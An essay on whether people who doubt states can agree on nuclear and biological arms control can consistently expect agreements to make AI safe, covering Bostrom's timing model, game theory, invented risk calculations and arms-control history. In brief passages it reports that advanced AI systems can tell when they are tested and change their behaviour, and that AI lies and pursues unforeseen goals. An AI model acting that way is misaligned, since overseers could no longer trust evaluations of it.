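# If States Cannot Agree on Arms Control, Can They Make AI Safe?

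## Why do some people think risky AI is needed because states cannot agree?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Asteroids and supervolcanoes pose such risks, but most people who write on the subject worry more about human-made dangers such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes a one-sentence statement, signed by a large group of AI experts in 2023, which says that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

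Some people accept that warning and want the AI anyway. They point out that the other dangers are real too, doubt that governments will ever remove them by treaty, and hope that a capable enough AI could. Critics answer that governments that cannot agree on warheads will probably not agree on keeping AI safe either. This consistency objection works only against people who hold a fairly specific set of beliefs.

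### How one project could add risk and remove it

The worry about AI centres on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that such a system would have the goals its developers intended. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives the standard reason why a wrong goal would be dangerous. More resources help with almost any goal, so even a system that only aimed to count the digits of pi might build mines and power plants until the Earth was uninhabitable. Loss of control means AI systems acting against their developers' wishes in ways that people can no longer correct.

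Estimates of the danger vary widely. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from the top AI conferences saw at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task.

If the same system's goals did match what people want, it might protect them better than anything has before. Nuclear war is a "state risk" in McAleese's terms, because the danger accumulates for as long as the arsenals exist. The arrival of superintelligence is a "step risk", because the danger is concentrated at the moment of transition. A civilisation that survives the transition with a friendly superintelligence could, in principle, use it to end the state risks. An extra year of delay therefore gives researchers more time to make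 the step safe, but also leaves the world exposed to every other danger for a year longer.

### The necessity claim

The necessity claim is that risky AI is justified because no less dangerous means will reduce other existential risks. Applied to weapons, it has three steps:

1. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens will go on threatening everyone.
2. States will not agree to remove those threats.
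3. Advanced AI could remove them.

The argument for taking the risk fails if any one of these claims is false. If states can agree, for example, a treaty is the safer solution.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Häggström (2025) describes a similar but shorter argument from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction by AI that a person would accept. His own is 2 per cent, because AI might save humanity from the many other threats it faces. Häggström thinks the present risk is well above 10 per cent. He also warns against applying the 2 per cent to each new model separately, because the risk accumulates. After about 35 releases at 2 per cent each, extinction would be more likely than survival.

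McAleese's figures for the threats that AI would remove come from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at about 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI. These are one person's careful judgements, not measurements, but the gap between nuclear war and engineered pandemics is wide enough to matter. A nuclear war that killed hundreds of millions would not be an existential catastrophe if the survivors could rebuild.

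McAleese guessed that each year of safety research would lower the risk from AI by about one percentage point. That is some 300 times the combined yearly risk he attributes to nuclear war, climate change, natural pandemics and natural disasters, so if those were the only other dangers, humanity could delay AI for centuries. But he also estimates that engineered pandemics and other future technologies pose a total risk of about 8 per cent over the century, close to Ord's figure for AI. On these numbers, the claim that risky AI is necessary depends far more on biology than on nuclear weapons. A treaty between governments also looks least sufficient for biology, because the technology could eventually let almost anyone cause a catastrophe. McAleese thinks that preventing one might then require universal surveillance or much better global coordination.

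### Why states might fail to agree

States can fail to agree even when their leaders are sensible and all of them would gain from agreement. This is a coordination failure, an outcome worse for all parties than one they could have reached by acting together. Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic choice, has two simple models of how this happens. In both, states A and B each choose whether to build a weapon or restrain themselves. The first number in each box is A's payoff, the second is B's, and higher is better.

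In the first model, the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining too and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by building. Building is therefore better for A whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both build and get 2, when both could have had 3 by restraining.

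In the trust dilemma, or stag hunt, each side prefers mutual restraint to everything else and defects only if it expects the other to.

| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A builds** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change in the payoffs is that each state would now rather live in a world without the weapon than be its only owner. A has no reason to build if it is confident that B will restrain itself, but it builds out of fear if it expects B to build. With these numbers, A should restrain itself whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same. Reassurance alone can solve a trust dilemma, whereas solving a prisoner's dilemma requires changing the payoffs.

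People disagree about which model fits AI itself. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes critics who think a moratorium on superintelligence is unfeasible because each state would have an incentive to defect, and other researchers who see the race as a trust dilemma.

Arms control means agreed limits on making, holding, testing or using weapons. An arms control agreement typically begins with the limits, such as a maximum number of warheads or a ban on producing a certain agent. It also needs verification, which means ways for each party to check that the others are complying, such as inspections, satellite images or exchanges of data. Finally, it needs some response to a breach, which may be a complaint to an international body, sanctions, or just the other side's right to withdraw and start building again.

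Verification and a credible response can change the payoffs in the first table. Suppose inspectors catch a cheating state with probability *d*, and its rival then builds as well, so the cheating state gets 2 instead of 4. Cheating now yields 4 − 2*d* on average, against 3 for keeping the agreement, so keeping it is better when *d* is above one half. A pessimist about weapons treaties thinks that detection is too unlikely, that the response would be too weak, or that rivals distrust each other too much to sign.

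### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to draw attention to the dangers of AI, has more recently tried to quantify the danger of not building superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building it to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the popular comparison to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient has perhaps some months to live, with a small but growing daily risk of death. The operation might kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, it brings many more years in better health. Bostrom argues that humanity likewise has no safe option of staying as it is, since about 170,000 people die every day.

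His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everybody, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

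Few people would act on that figure, and Bostrom quickly moves on to when to launch. Waiting lets safety research reduce the risk, but about 2.5 per cent of people die in each year of waiting. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, the equations in his appendix imply that it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. That takes a little over nine years if the risk starts at 50 per cent. Later versions of the model allow for people who care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives, and these changes tend to lengthen the wait.

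He also expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists, when researchers can study the system itself. In many versions of the model, the best choice is therefore to pause at that point for months or a few years. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the capability quickly, then be ready to slow down before full deployment.

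This supports only part of the claim that risky AI is needed because states cannot agree. Bostrom believes the world faces other existential risks that look set to increase, and he writes that a well-behaved superintelligence could counter new bioweapons and help to avoid war. But his main concern is the deaths of people now alive, and nearly all the deaths in his calculation come from age and disease. No treaty could abolish those, so his case does not depend on whether states can agree about weapons.

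A rough calculation shows how much Bostrom's result depends on deaths from age and disease. Counting only nuclear war and engineered pandemics, at Ord's rates, lowers the yearly hazard from 2.5 per cent to about 0.03 per cent. Bostrom's equations then favour waiting until the risk from AI is down to about a third of 1 per cent. Starting from a risk of 50 per cent, that takes nearly fifty years instead of nine. The exact length of the wait means little, because the calculation spreads Ord's risks evenly over the century and assumes that safety research never slows down. A sharp rise in the biological threat would shorten the wait. Even so, someone who wants to hurry because of weapons cannot rely on Bostrom's 97 per cent figure.

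His calculation is also "person-affecting", meaning that it counts only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves for later work the impersonal view, which also counts future generations and makes existential risk matter most. In a footnote, he recalls his 2003 finding that, on the impersonal view, even very long delays to technology can be right if they lower existential risk.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström sharply criticises Bostrom for counting only people alive today and measuring mostly their well-being, when many of them also care what happens to humanity after they die. He suspects that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a shot at living to 1,000. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and argues that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble. Finally,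 he accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, the tactic of advancing a bold position and retreating to a modest one under attack, since Bostrom can always reply that he was only working out what one perspective implies.

That last charge seems too harsh, since Bostrom states the restriction in his abstract and denies that his analysis implies any particular policy. The complaint about preferences is stronger. Bostrom thinks people's concern for their children and their concern for their parents roughly cancel out, but this still leaves out anyone not yet born. The disagreement is largely about whose interests count, which is unusual. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse arguments about AI made by guests on the Lex Fridman podcast, and found that disagreements over existential risk came mainly from forecasts and beliefs about causes.

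Bostrom is also wary of the alternative, a deliberate pause, because a badly designed one could leave the world worse off. It might come too early and discredit later calls for caution. It might exempt the military and push the work into secret weapons programmes, or hold back AI systems while computer hardware keeps improving, so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. An international ban raises the problem shown in the first table, since some parties may cheat with covert programmes and others may start a conflict by accusing them of cheating. Enforcement tight enough to prevent cheating could make the ban permanent or even lead to a global tyranny.

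He is more hopeful about a smaller agreement. If American and Chinese projects were equally advanced and close to building dangerous systems, he thinks the two sides might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors to confirm that the biggest AI centres were idle. This would be a verifiable limit agreed between rivals, much like the arms agreements that the necessity claim assumes states will not make.

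## What exactly does the consistency objection say?

Bostrom hopes the United States and China might one day suspend large training runs together. Both countries would also have to sign any nuclear treaty that covered all the great powers. People who think the two will never agree to limit warheads therefore need to explain why they would agree to suspend AI training. The consistency objection uses this demand as an argument against building risky AI.

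### The premises

Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. Agreements to limit nuclear and biological weapons fail because of certain causes, K.
2. Safe AI needs a lasting agreement among the same states.
3. K would affect that agreement at least as strongly.
4. So anyone who rejects arms control as hopeless should expect unsafe AI.

K is whatever the pessimist blames for the failure of arms control, such as distrust between rivals or the difficulty of catching cheats. The critic, who need not believe K, takes it from the person who wants to build risky AI and asks what else it implies. Philosophers call this an internal critique. It relies only on what the opponent believes, so it can work against a particular opponent even if arms control has done rather well.

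The conclusion follows. If K would defeat an AI agreement as surely as it defeats arms agreements, and AI cannot be safe without an agreement, then anyone who believes K should expect AI to be unsafe. The defender of risky AI started from the claim that arms agreements fail, and so can hardly deny it. The defender can still say that developers could make AI safe without an agreement, or that K is weaker for AI than for weapons.

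In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) think humanity is unlikely to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe by much unless countries cooperate, which is almost exactly the position the objection requires. Part of their reasoning concerns racing, which means developing AI faster than one otherwise would to be ahead of a rival. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of mental task. If AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else and no agreement is on offer, racing looks like one of the few ways for a state to protect itself. They also argue that most safeguards work only if several or all of the leading developers adopt them.

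They count as a catastrophe anything as bad as the deaths of 100 million people, whether the cause is loss of control, a dictator's misuse of AGI or a war to stop a rival from getting it. This definition is broader than existential risk, which matters for the objection because some of these dangers require an agreement more than others. One careful company might build a system that obeys it, but no company can stop a preventive war by being careful.

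An agreement also doesn't have to be a treaty. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, observes that the whole world coordinates on eating hardly any sand, because hardly anyone wants to. Many countries have also held back from human cloning without any explicit bargain, although she thinks cloning might have made them more competitive. If restraint on AI could spread like this, K might matter less, since distrust and cheating do the most harm where people have a reason to cheat.

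Whether K carries over from weapons to AI depends a lot on how general it is. Some pessimists think that states never keep promises that require them to give something up. If so, an AI agreement would fail too, but this is hard to believe, because states keep many such promises about trade and aviation. Others have a narrower complaint, for example that a vaccine factory could secretly make pathogens without inspectors noticing. This is more believable, but it implies nothing about AI until someone shows that data centres pose a similar problem. The objection is therefore stronger against people who are pessimistic about states in general than against people who know exactly why a particular treaty is weak.

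There is some evidence that the causes are similar. *My new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, by a scholar of international relations, summarises a study of the bomb's history. The study concludes that two features of nuclear weapons explain why states built them and still have them. One is that, when the bomb was new, people disagreed about whether it threatened humanity's existence. The scholar thinks these features probably apply to climate engineering too, but only "possibly" to AI. Experts certainly disagree about the danger of AI in the same way.

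Checking compliance might even be harder for AI than for weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that AI is difficult to count, unlike planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are imprecise. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who want an agreement, admit that enforcement would have to be very strong and might have to respond to quite small violations. They know of few concrete proposals for such enforcement.

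The phrase "the same states" fits nuclear weapons better than biology, however. The United States and China lead in AI and both have nuclear weapons, so a nuclear agreement and an AI agreement would involve some of the same governments. The biological danger may not come from states at all. Someone who despairs of biological agreements for that reason could still hope for an AI agreement between two leading countries.

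### The dilemma

The objection also has a shorter form. Either states can make lasting agreements about dangerous technology, or they cannot.

- If they can, they can limit weapons directly. Less risky means exist, and nobody needs AI for the purpose.
- If they cannot, they will not agree on AI safety either. AI will not be safe, and building it adds to the danger.

Either way, the claim that risky AI is necessary fails. This version of the objection applies whatever someone thinks of arms control, but it assumes that the ability to agree is a single ability that states either have or lack. States might agree on AI but not on weapons, and the defender of risky AI is counting on that.

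Each half of the dilemma also makes an assumption about danger, and a defender can attack either one. The hopeful half assumes that a world with arms limits would be at least as safe as one with well-regulated AI. The gloomy half assumes that AI without an agreement would be at least as dangerous as weapons without one.

*Artificial intelligence as exit strategy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes a position very close to the one the dilemma targets. The writer regards nuclear war as a funnel, because financial, ecological and political crises all make war more likely and any war between great powers could become nuclear. Trade and prosperity seemed to reduce the danger for about 25 years after the Cold War, but the trend reversed when Russia and China became more autocratic. The writer concludes that human institutions make too many mistakes to live with nuclear weapons indefinitely,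 and that AGI may offer a way out. It could foresee consequences better than people can and would have no national interests, so countries might accept its proposals. The article ends by urging humanity to "recklessly gamble for resurrection".

The consistency objection is that the same error-prone institutions would be building the AGI. The writer does not expect states to behave better over AI than over warheads, but argues that AI is less dangerous than people fear. According to the article, if AI regularly destroyed its makers, the AIs would survive and spread across the galaxy, and astronomers would see signs of them. Astronomers see none, so the article concludes that nuclear war is more likely than AI to destroy civilisations.

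This is weak evidence, because friendly AIs would presumably spread too. An empty sky therefore suggests only that few nearby civilisations have reached AGI of any kind, and doesn't show what usually happens to those that do. The article also gives reasons to doubt that AGI is close, including that cars could not yet drive themselves in big cities, which is no longer true. Still, someone with better reasons to think that unregulated AI is fairly safe would escape the dilemma.

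The article also lists remedies for nuclear war that need neither AGI nor a treaty, such as missile shields, less concentrated cities and industries, and artificial food for a nuclear winter. These may be expensive or unrealistic, but if some of them would work, AI would be unnecessary even if states never agreed on anything.

### How much the objection claims

On the strong reading, the objection proves that racing to build AI must end badly. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) comes close to this. It describes a way of thinking in which no participant can stop alone, because each one's commitment to race makes the others feel that they must keep racing. The winner would then have to prevent everyone else from continuing, or the others would soon have superintelligence too. The companies' plan for safety is to have each generation of AI help align the next, meaning give it the goals its developers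 intend. Nobody has examined this plan carefully enough.

The race could still end if the participants came to see it as suicidal rather than winnable. But if understanding the danger can stop the race, an AI agreement has a chance even if rivals do not trust each other about weapons. The strong reading therefore requires both that agreement on AI is nearly impossible and that AI without agreement nearly always goes wrong, a gloomier view than most of its sympathisers hold. Katzke and Futerman make a related criticism that does not rely on arms control in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), arguing that the assumptions that make racing seem necessary also make it unwise.

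The modest reading is that the defender owes a reason for treating weapons and AI differently. This is much easier to support, because the critic does not need to know whether an AI agreement will fail. The critic only needs to show that the defender gave a general reason to expect agreements to fail and then exempted the one that matters to the defender's plan. The defender can answer by naming a difference between the two cases, and they can then argue about whether it is big enough.

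Grace's best-known complaint is of this modest kind. She imagines people who fear AI and try to prevent disaster by designing a godlike machine of perfect goodness. They give up after fifteen years, and someone suggests trying to stop people from building dangerous AI instead. They reply that this would mean coordinating many people, and that they may be arrogant, but "we aren't delusional". Grace thinks people should not apply "such different standards of ambition" to the two projects. She adds that the field of technical safety research would not exist if people had brought the same "can't do attitude" to it.

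Grace compares a technical project with a political one, whereas the consistency objection compares two political ones. It is reasonable to treat the two kinds of problem differently, because one brilliant team might solve a technical problem for everybody, while stopping AI development needs the cooperation of almost everyone capable of it. She replies that the technical task is harder than it sounds, because the team has to finish a safe machine before anyone else finishes a dangerous one. A race against other people is partly a political problem, so the two tasks are less different than they appear.

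Grace also lists the reasons people have given her for not trying to slow AI down. One is that coordinating the whole world is too hard, and another is that advanced AI would reduce other existential risks by more than it adds. The objection applies most naturally to people who give both reasons. By 2022, Grace had not heard the second reason for some time, and she quotes a version Nick Beckstead wrote in 2015. He had found that speeding up AI could easily reduce humanity's total exposure to the most extreme catastrophes, provided the world survived AI itself.

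In Tokyo in March 2025, the historian Yuval Noah Harari made a similar complaint about trust, which Keio University X Dignity Center's *Special Talk Event with Prof. Yuval Noah Harari* (2025) records. He said that he asks people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Baidu, why they are in such a hurry. Some tell him that they would like to slow down but cannot trust their competitors to do the same. When he then asks whether they can trust the superintelligent AI they are developing, they say yes. In *AI and the Paradox of Trust* (2025), a talk in Beijing eight days later, Harari said he finds this odd because people have thousands of years of experience with human beings and the lust for power, but almost none with AI, which already lies and adopts goals that its developers did not foresee.

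This is one man's account of private conversations, and the developers could reply that they distrust a competitor because its interests conflict with theirs and they cannot look inside its laboratory. They can test their own machine and retrain it if it misbehaves. Trusting the machine while distrusting the competitor would then be consistent.

This defence depends on reliable tests, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that the most advanced systems can often tell when someone is testing them and sometimes change their behaviour. Racing also leaves less time for tests. So Harari's developers may not be contradicting themselves, but they are hurrying partly because they distrust each other, and hurrying gives them less reason to trust their machines.

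### An example with invented numbers

A defender who must justify treating the cases differently needs to know how big a difference would be enough. Let *a* be the chance that states reach lasting limits on weapons, and *s* the chance that they reach a lasting agreement on AI safety. The risks below are invented only to show how the argument works. Each is the total existential risk from all causes over some fixed period.

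Suppose the risk without advanced AI is 2 per cent if arms limits hold and 10 per cent if they do not. If somebody builds AI, the risk is 3 per cent with a safety agreement and 20 per cent without one. In percentage points, the expected risks are

- without AI: 2*a* + 10(1 − *a*) = 10 − 8*a*
- with AI: 3*s* + 20(1 − *s*) = 20 − 17*s*

A high and a low value for each chance give four combinations:

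| Chance of arms limits (*a*) | Chance of AI agreement (*s*) | Risk without AI | Risk with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9.2% | 18.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 2.8% | 18.3% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.8% | 4.7% |

On the estimates of people who are pessimistic about both agreements, building AI would double the risk. On the estimates of people who are optimistic about both, it would still raise the risk from 2.8 to 4.7 per cent. AI reduces the risk only for someone who thinks states will probably fail on weapons and probably succeed on AI. Whenever *a* and *s* are equal, AI adds 10 − 9*a* percentage points, which is always at least 1.

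If *a* stays at 0.1, building AI breaks even when 20 − 17*s* equals 9.2, so *s* must be about 0.64. Someone who defends building AI but is pessimistic about arms control therefore has to believe that an agreement on AI safety is more than six times as likely as lasting limits on weapons. One or two ways in which AI is easier to regulate would not normally justify a gap of that size.

Showing that the two chances are unrelated would not be enough either. Suppose someone starts with both at 0.5, so the risk is 6 per cent without AI and 11.5 per cent with it. After reading about some broken treaties, they lower *a* to 0.1, which raises the risk without AI to 9.2 per cent. If they also lower *s* to 0.1, the risk with AI rises to 18.3 per cent, and if they lower it only to 0.3, the risk rises to 14.9 per cent. If the broken treaties are no evidence about AI, *s* stays at 0.5 and the risk with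 AI stays at 11.5 per cent, which is still higher than 9.2. The defender needs independent grounds for thinking an AI agreement likely.

The other way to defend the case is to argue that AI without an agreement is less dangerous than assumed. With *a* and *s* both at 0.1, building AI breaks even when the risk without an agreement is about 9.9 per cent instead of 20. The defender can also combine the two arguments. If *s* is 0.5, the risk without an agreement has to fall only to 15.4 per cent.

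The danger of AI without an agreement matters only in comparison with the danger of weapons without limits. If both posed a 20 per cent risk, the pessimist's totals would be nearly equal, at 18.2 per cent without AI and 18.3 per cent with it. This is why the defender in *Artificial intelligence as exit strategy* dwells on how close nuclear war has come.

So the objection depends on how far *a* and *s* move together, and on how dangerous AI is without an agreement. People do seem to link the two chances. *How good is humanity at coordination?* describes two camps in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. One camp looks at the long list of nuclear near misses and concludes that people cannot handle very dangerous technology. The other is reassured that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. The writer, who belongs to the first camp,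 says the subject mostly comes up in disagreements about AI, where the second camp tends to put the existential risk between 1 and 10 per cent. This is only the writer's impression, and people can link two things without good reason, but it suggests that being gloomy about weapons and cheerful about AI agreements is fairly unusual.

### What the objection cannot do

The objection does not show that AI is unsafe. In the example, the 20 per cent risk from AI without an agreement is an assumption that the objection does nothing to support. Someone who puts that risk at 5 per cent gets a total of 4.8 per cent with AI, compared with 9.2 per cent without it, even when *a* and *s* are both 0.1. Only evidence about AI itself could change that person's mind. A defender could also answer the objection by becoming more hopeful about arms control. That would remove both the inconsistency and the argument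 that AI is necessary, but it would not show how dangerous AI is.

The objection also has no force against people who are already pessimistic about both kinds of agreement. One reader who replied to *Artificial intelligence as exit strategy* thinks that present-day civilisation is "woefully inadequate" for nuclear weapons and advanced AI alike. This reader would accept an extra decade of nuclear risk in return for a decade of safety research during a pause, and hopes that experimental institutions, such as governments run partly by prediction markets, might eventually do better. This position is consistent, though it may have a practical problem, since a pause also needs an agreement.

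Other people are pessimistic about safety and want to go ahead anyway. Bostrom argues that the prospect of longer lives can justify even a high risk of catastrophe. If he accepted that states will probably fail to make AI safe, he would raise his estimate of that risk and might recommend a longer wait, but he would not be contradicting himself.

The example's column for the risk without AI also depends on the assumption that if one country or company decides not to build it, nobody else will. Pessimists about agreements have particular reason to doubt this. Suppose that a more reckless rival's AI would carry a total risk of 25 per cent, and that the rival builds it with probability *q* if the careful country holds back. With *a* and *s* at 0.1, holding back carries a risk of 9.2 + 15.8*q* per cent, which is worse than building when *q* is above about 0.58. If the rival's AI would be no more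 dangerous than one's own, holding back is no worse than building, however likely the rival is to go ahead.

This is a respectable argument for building AI, but the consistency objection doesn't address it. The argument justifies AI as a defence against other people's AI and has little to do with nuclear weapons or pathogens.

### Optimists have to be consistent too

People who support AI treaties often cite arms control to show that enemies can cooperate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point to the Cold War, although they do not estimate how likely cooperation on AI is. Grace lists nuclear non-proliferation among the impressive things the world has coordinated on. If the record of arms control is a reason to raise *s*, it is also a reason to raise *a*, probably by more, since the record is about weapons.

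The objection applies to people who argue both that the world needs AI to save it from weapons and that treaties can make AI safe. A company might claim that it must build superintelligence because nuclear war is otherwise only a matter of time, and also reassure the public that a treaty like the nuclear ones will keep superintelligence safe. That reassurance implies that treaties work, in which case governments should try another nuclear treaty before anyone takes the risk of building superintelligence. The objection does not apply to Grace or to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, because they do not argue that the world needs AI to save it from weapons.

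The company still has one good reply, which is that arms limits might hold and yet do little about the worst dangers, particularly if small groups learn to engineer pathogens. Suppose that successful limits reduced the risk only to 5 per cent, instead of 2. With *a* and *s* both at 0.9, the risk would then be 5.5 per cent without AI and 4.7 per cent with it, so a consistent optimist could favour building AI. But the case for building it would then depend on dangers that treaties cannot address, and the failure of states to agree about nuclear weapons would be irrelevant.

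## Has arms control really failed?

The consistency objection starts from the pessimist's claim that agreements on weapons fail. Whether an agreement has failed depends on what the states that made it wanted. They may have wanted to stop a weapon from spreading to more states, to cap or cut the number its owners hold, or to abolish it. Governments have been much better at stopping the spread of weapons than at abolishing them, and people who call arms control a failure often have only abolition in mind.

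States first tried to abolish nuclear weapons. In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic production, from the uranium mine onwards. The authority would have inspectors, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States, then the only country with the bomb, would destroy its weapons once the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their weapons before discussing controls. When a UN commission voted on the Baruch Plan at the end of the year, ten members supported it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan could not work without Soviet agreement, so it failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

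### Stopping the spread

In March 1963, President Kennedy told reporters he was haunted by the thought that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970, instead of four, and fifteen or twenty by 1975. More than sixty years later there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

Kennedy was arguing for a test ban when he gave his figures, and they described what might happen "unless we are successful", so they are not a neutral forecast of a world without treaties. He got part of what he wanted in August 1963, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could detect such tests with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no inspectors. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the two sides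 disagreed about inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year, the Soviets offered three, and the treaty did not ban underground tests. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), signed in 1968 and in force since 1970, directly addresses the spread of nuclear weapons. The five states that had already tested a bomb promised to pursue disarmament. The other parties promised not to acquire one and to accept inspections, in exchange for help with civilian nuclear power. The treaty now has 191 parties. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined, cheated, left in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa built six bombs outside the treaty, dismantled them and then joined. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads left on their territory.

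The treaty is nevertheless in trouble. Its members meet about every five years to review it, and the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the latest conference, in New York, closed on 22 May without an agreed document, as the previous two had. The American delegation insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), the draft had by then also lost its call for the United States and Russia to negotiate new limits on their arsenals.

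A treaty does not end when its review conference fails to agree on a document. The conference works by consensus, so a few delegations can block a text that nearly everyone else accepts. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, points out that each of the three failures came from a single regional dispute: a proposed Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction in 2015, Ukraine in 2022 and Iran in 2026.

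The dispute over Iran is more worrying than the missing document. WTOP News' *Conference at UN to review nuclear nonproliferation treaty fails to reach agreement* (2026) reports that Iran has enriched uranium to near weapons grade, though it says its programme is civilian, and has kept inspectors out of the sites that the United States bombed in June 2025. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. Governments without the bomb might reasonably conclude that inspections do not protect a country from attack, and that North Korea made the safer choice by leaving the treaty and arming itself. So far no other member has left.

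### Caps and cuts

In the SALT I agreement of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of their long-range missile launchers. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two sides destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch the factory gates. START I, signed in 1991, limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads. New START, signed by the United States and Russia in 2010, limited each to 1,550 on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The two treaties count warheads differently, so their limits are only roughly comparable.

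The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,000 in 1986. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that 12,187 remained in January 2026, a fall of about 83 per cent. The United States and Russia still hold almost 86 per cent of the remaining warheads.

The decline has nearly stopped, however. Kristensen and Korda explain that the total now falls only because the United States and Russia are still dismantling warheads they retired years ago. The country figures in *Forces nucléaires mondiales* (2026), a table from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, show that the American and Russian stocks of retired warheads shrank by about 265 between January 2025 and January 2026. But the number of usable warheads in the world rose by about 130, to 9,745, and the institute counted 80 retired French warheads that were not in its earlier figures, so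 the total fell by only 54. Part of the rise in usable warheads comes from a reassessment of Russia's forces, not from new weapons. Still, it was the ninth annual rise in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), a publication by campaigners for abolition.

The treaties had been falling apart for some time. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. Russia has since fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at Ukraine with a conventional warhead and deployed it in Belarus. In 2023 Russia revoked its ratification of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, which the United States had never ratified.

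New START expired on 5 February 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) describes the events leading up to its expiry. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 President Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the treaty's limits. He later offered to observe them for a year after the treaty ended if Washington did the same, but President Trump did not commit to this.

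The American case for letting New START expire has some merit. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), the State Department official Thomas DiNanno calls a treaty with only one other nuclear power inappropriate, because it would ignore China's growing arsenal and Russia's many short-range weapons. Russia replies that Britain and France should then be included too. China says its own arsenal is far too small to be part of any reduction. Meeting the American and Russian demands would take a treaty among five powers, covering more types of weapon than New START did, and nobody has begun to negotiate one.

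China's arsenal grew from about 200 warheads in 2020 to over 600, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026), and experts cited by Fox News expect about 1,000 by 2030. Kristensen and Korda put the total at 620 in January 2026, only 20 more than a year earlier, and report that China already has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. But the United States has about 3,700 usable warheads, six times as many, so Beijing's argument is more than an excuse. The United States fears how large China's arsenal will eventually become.

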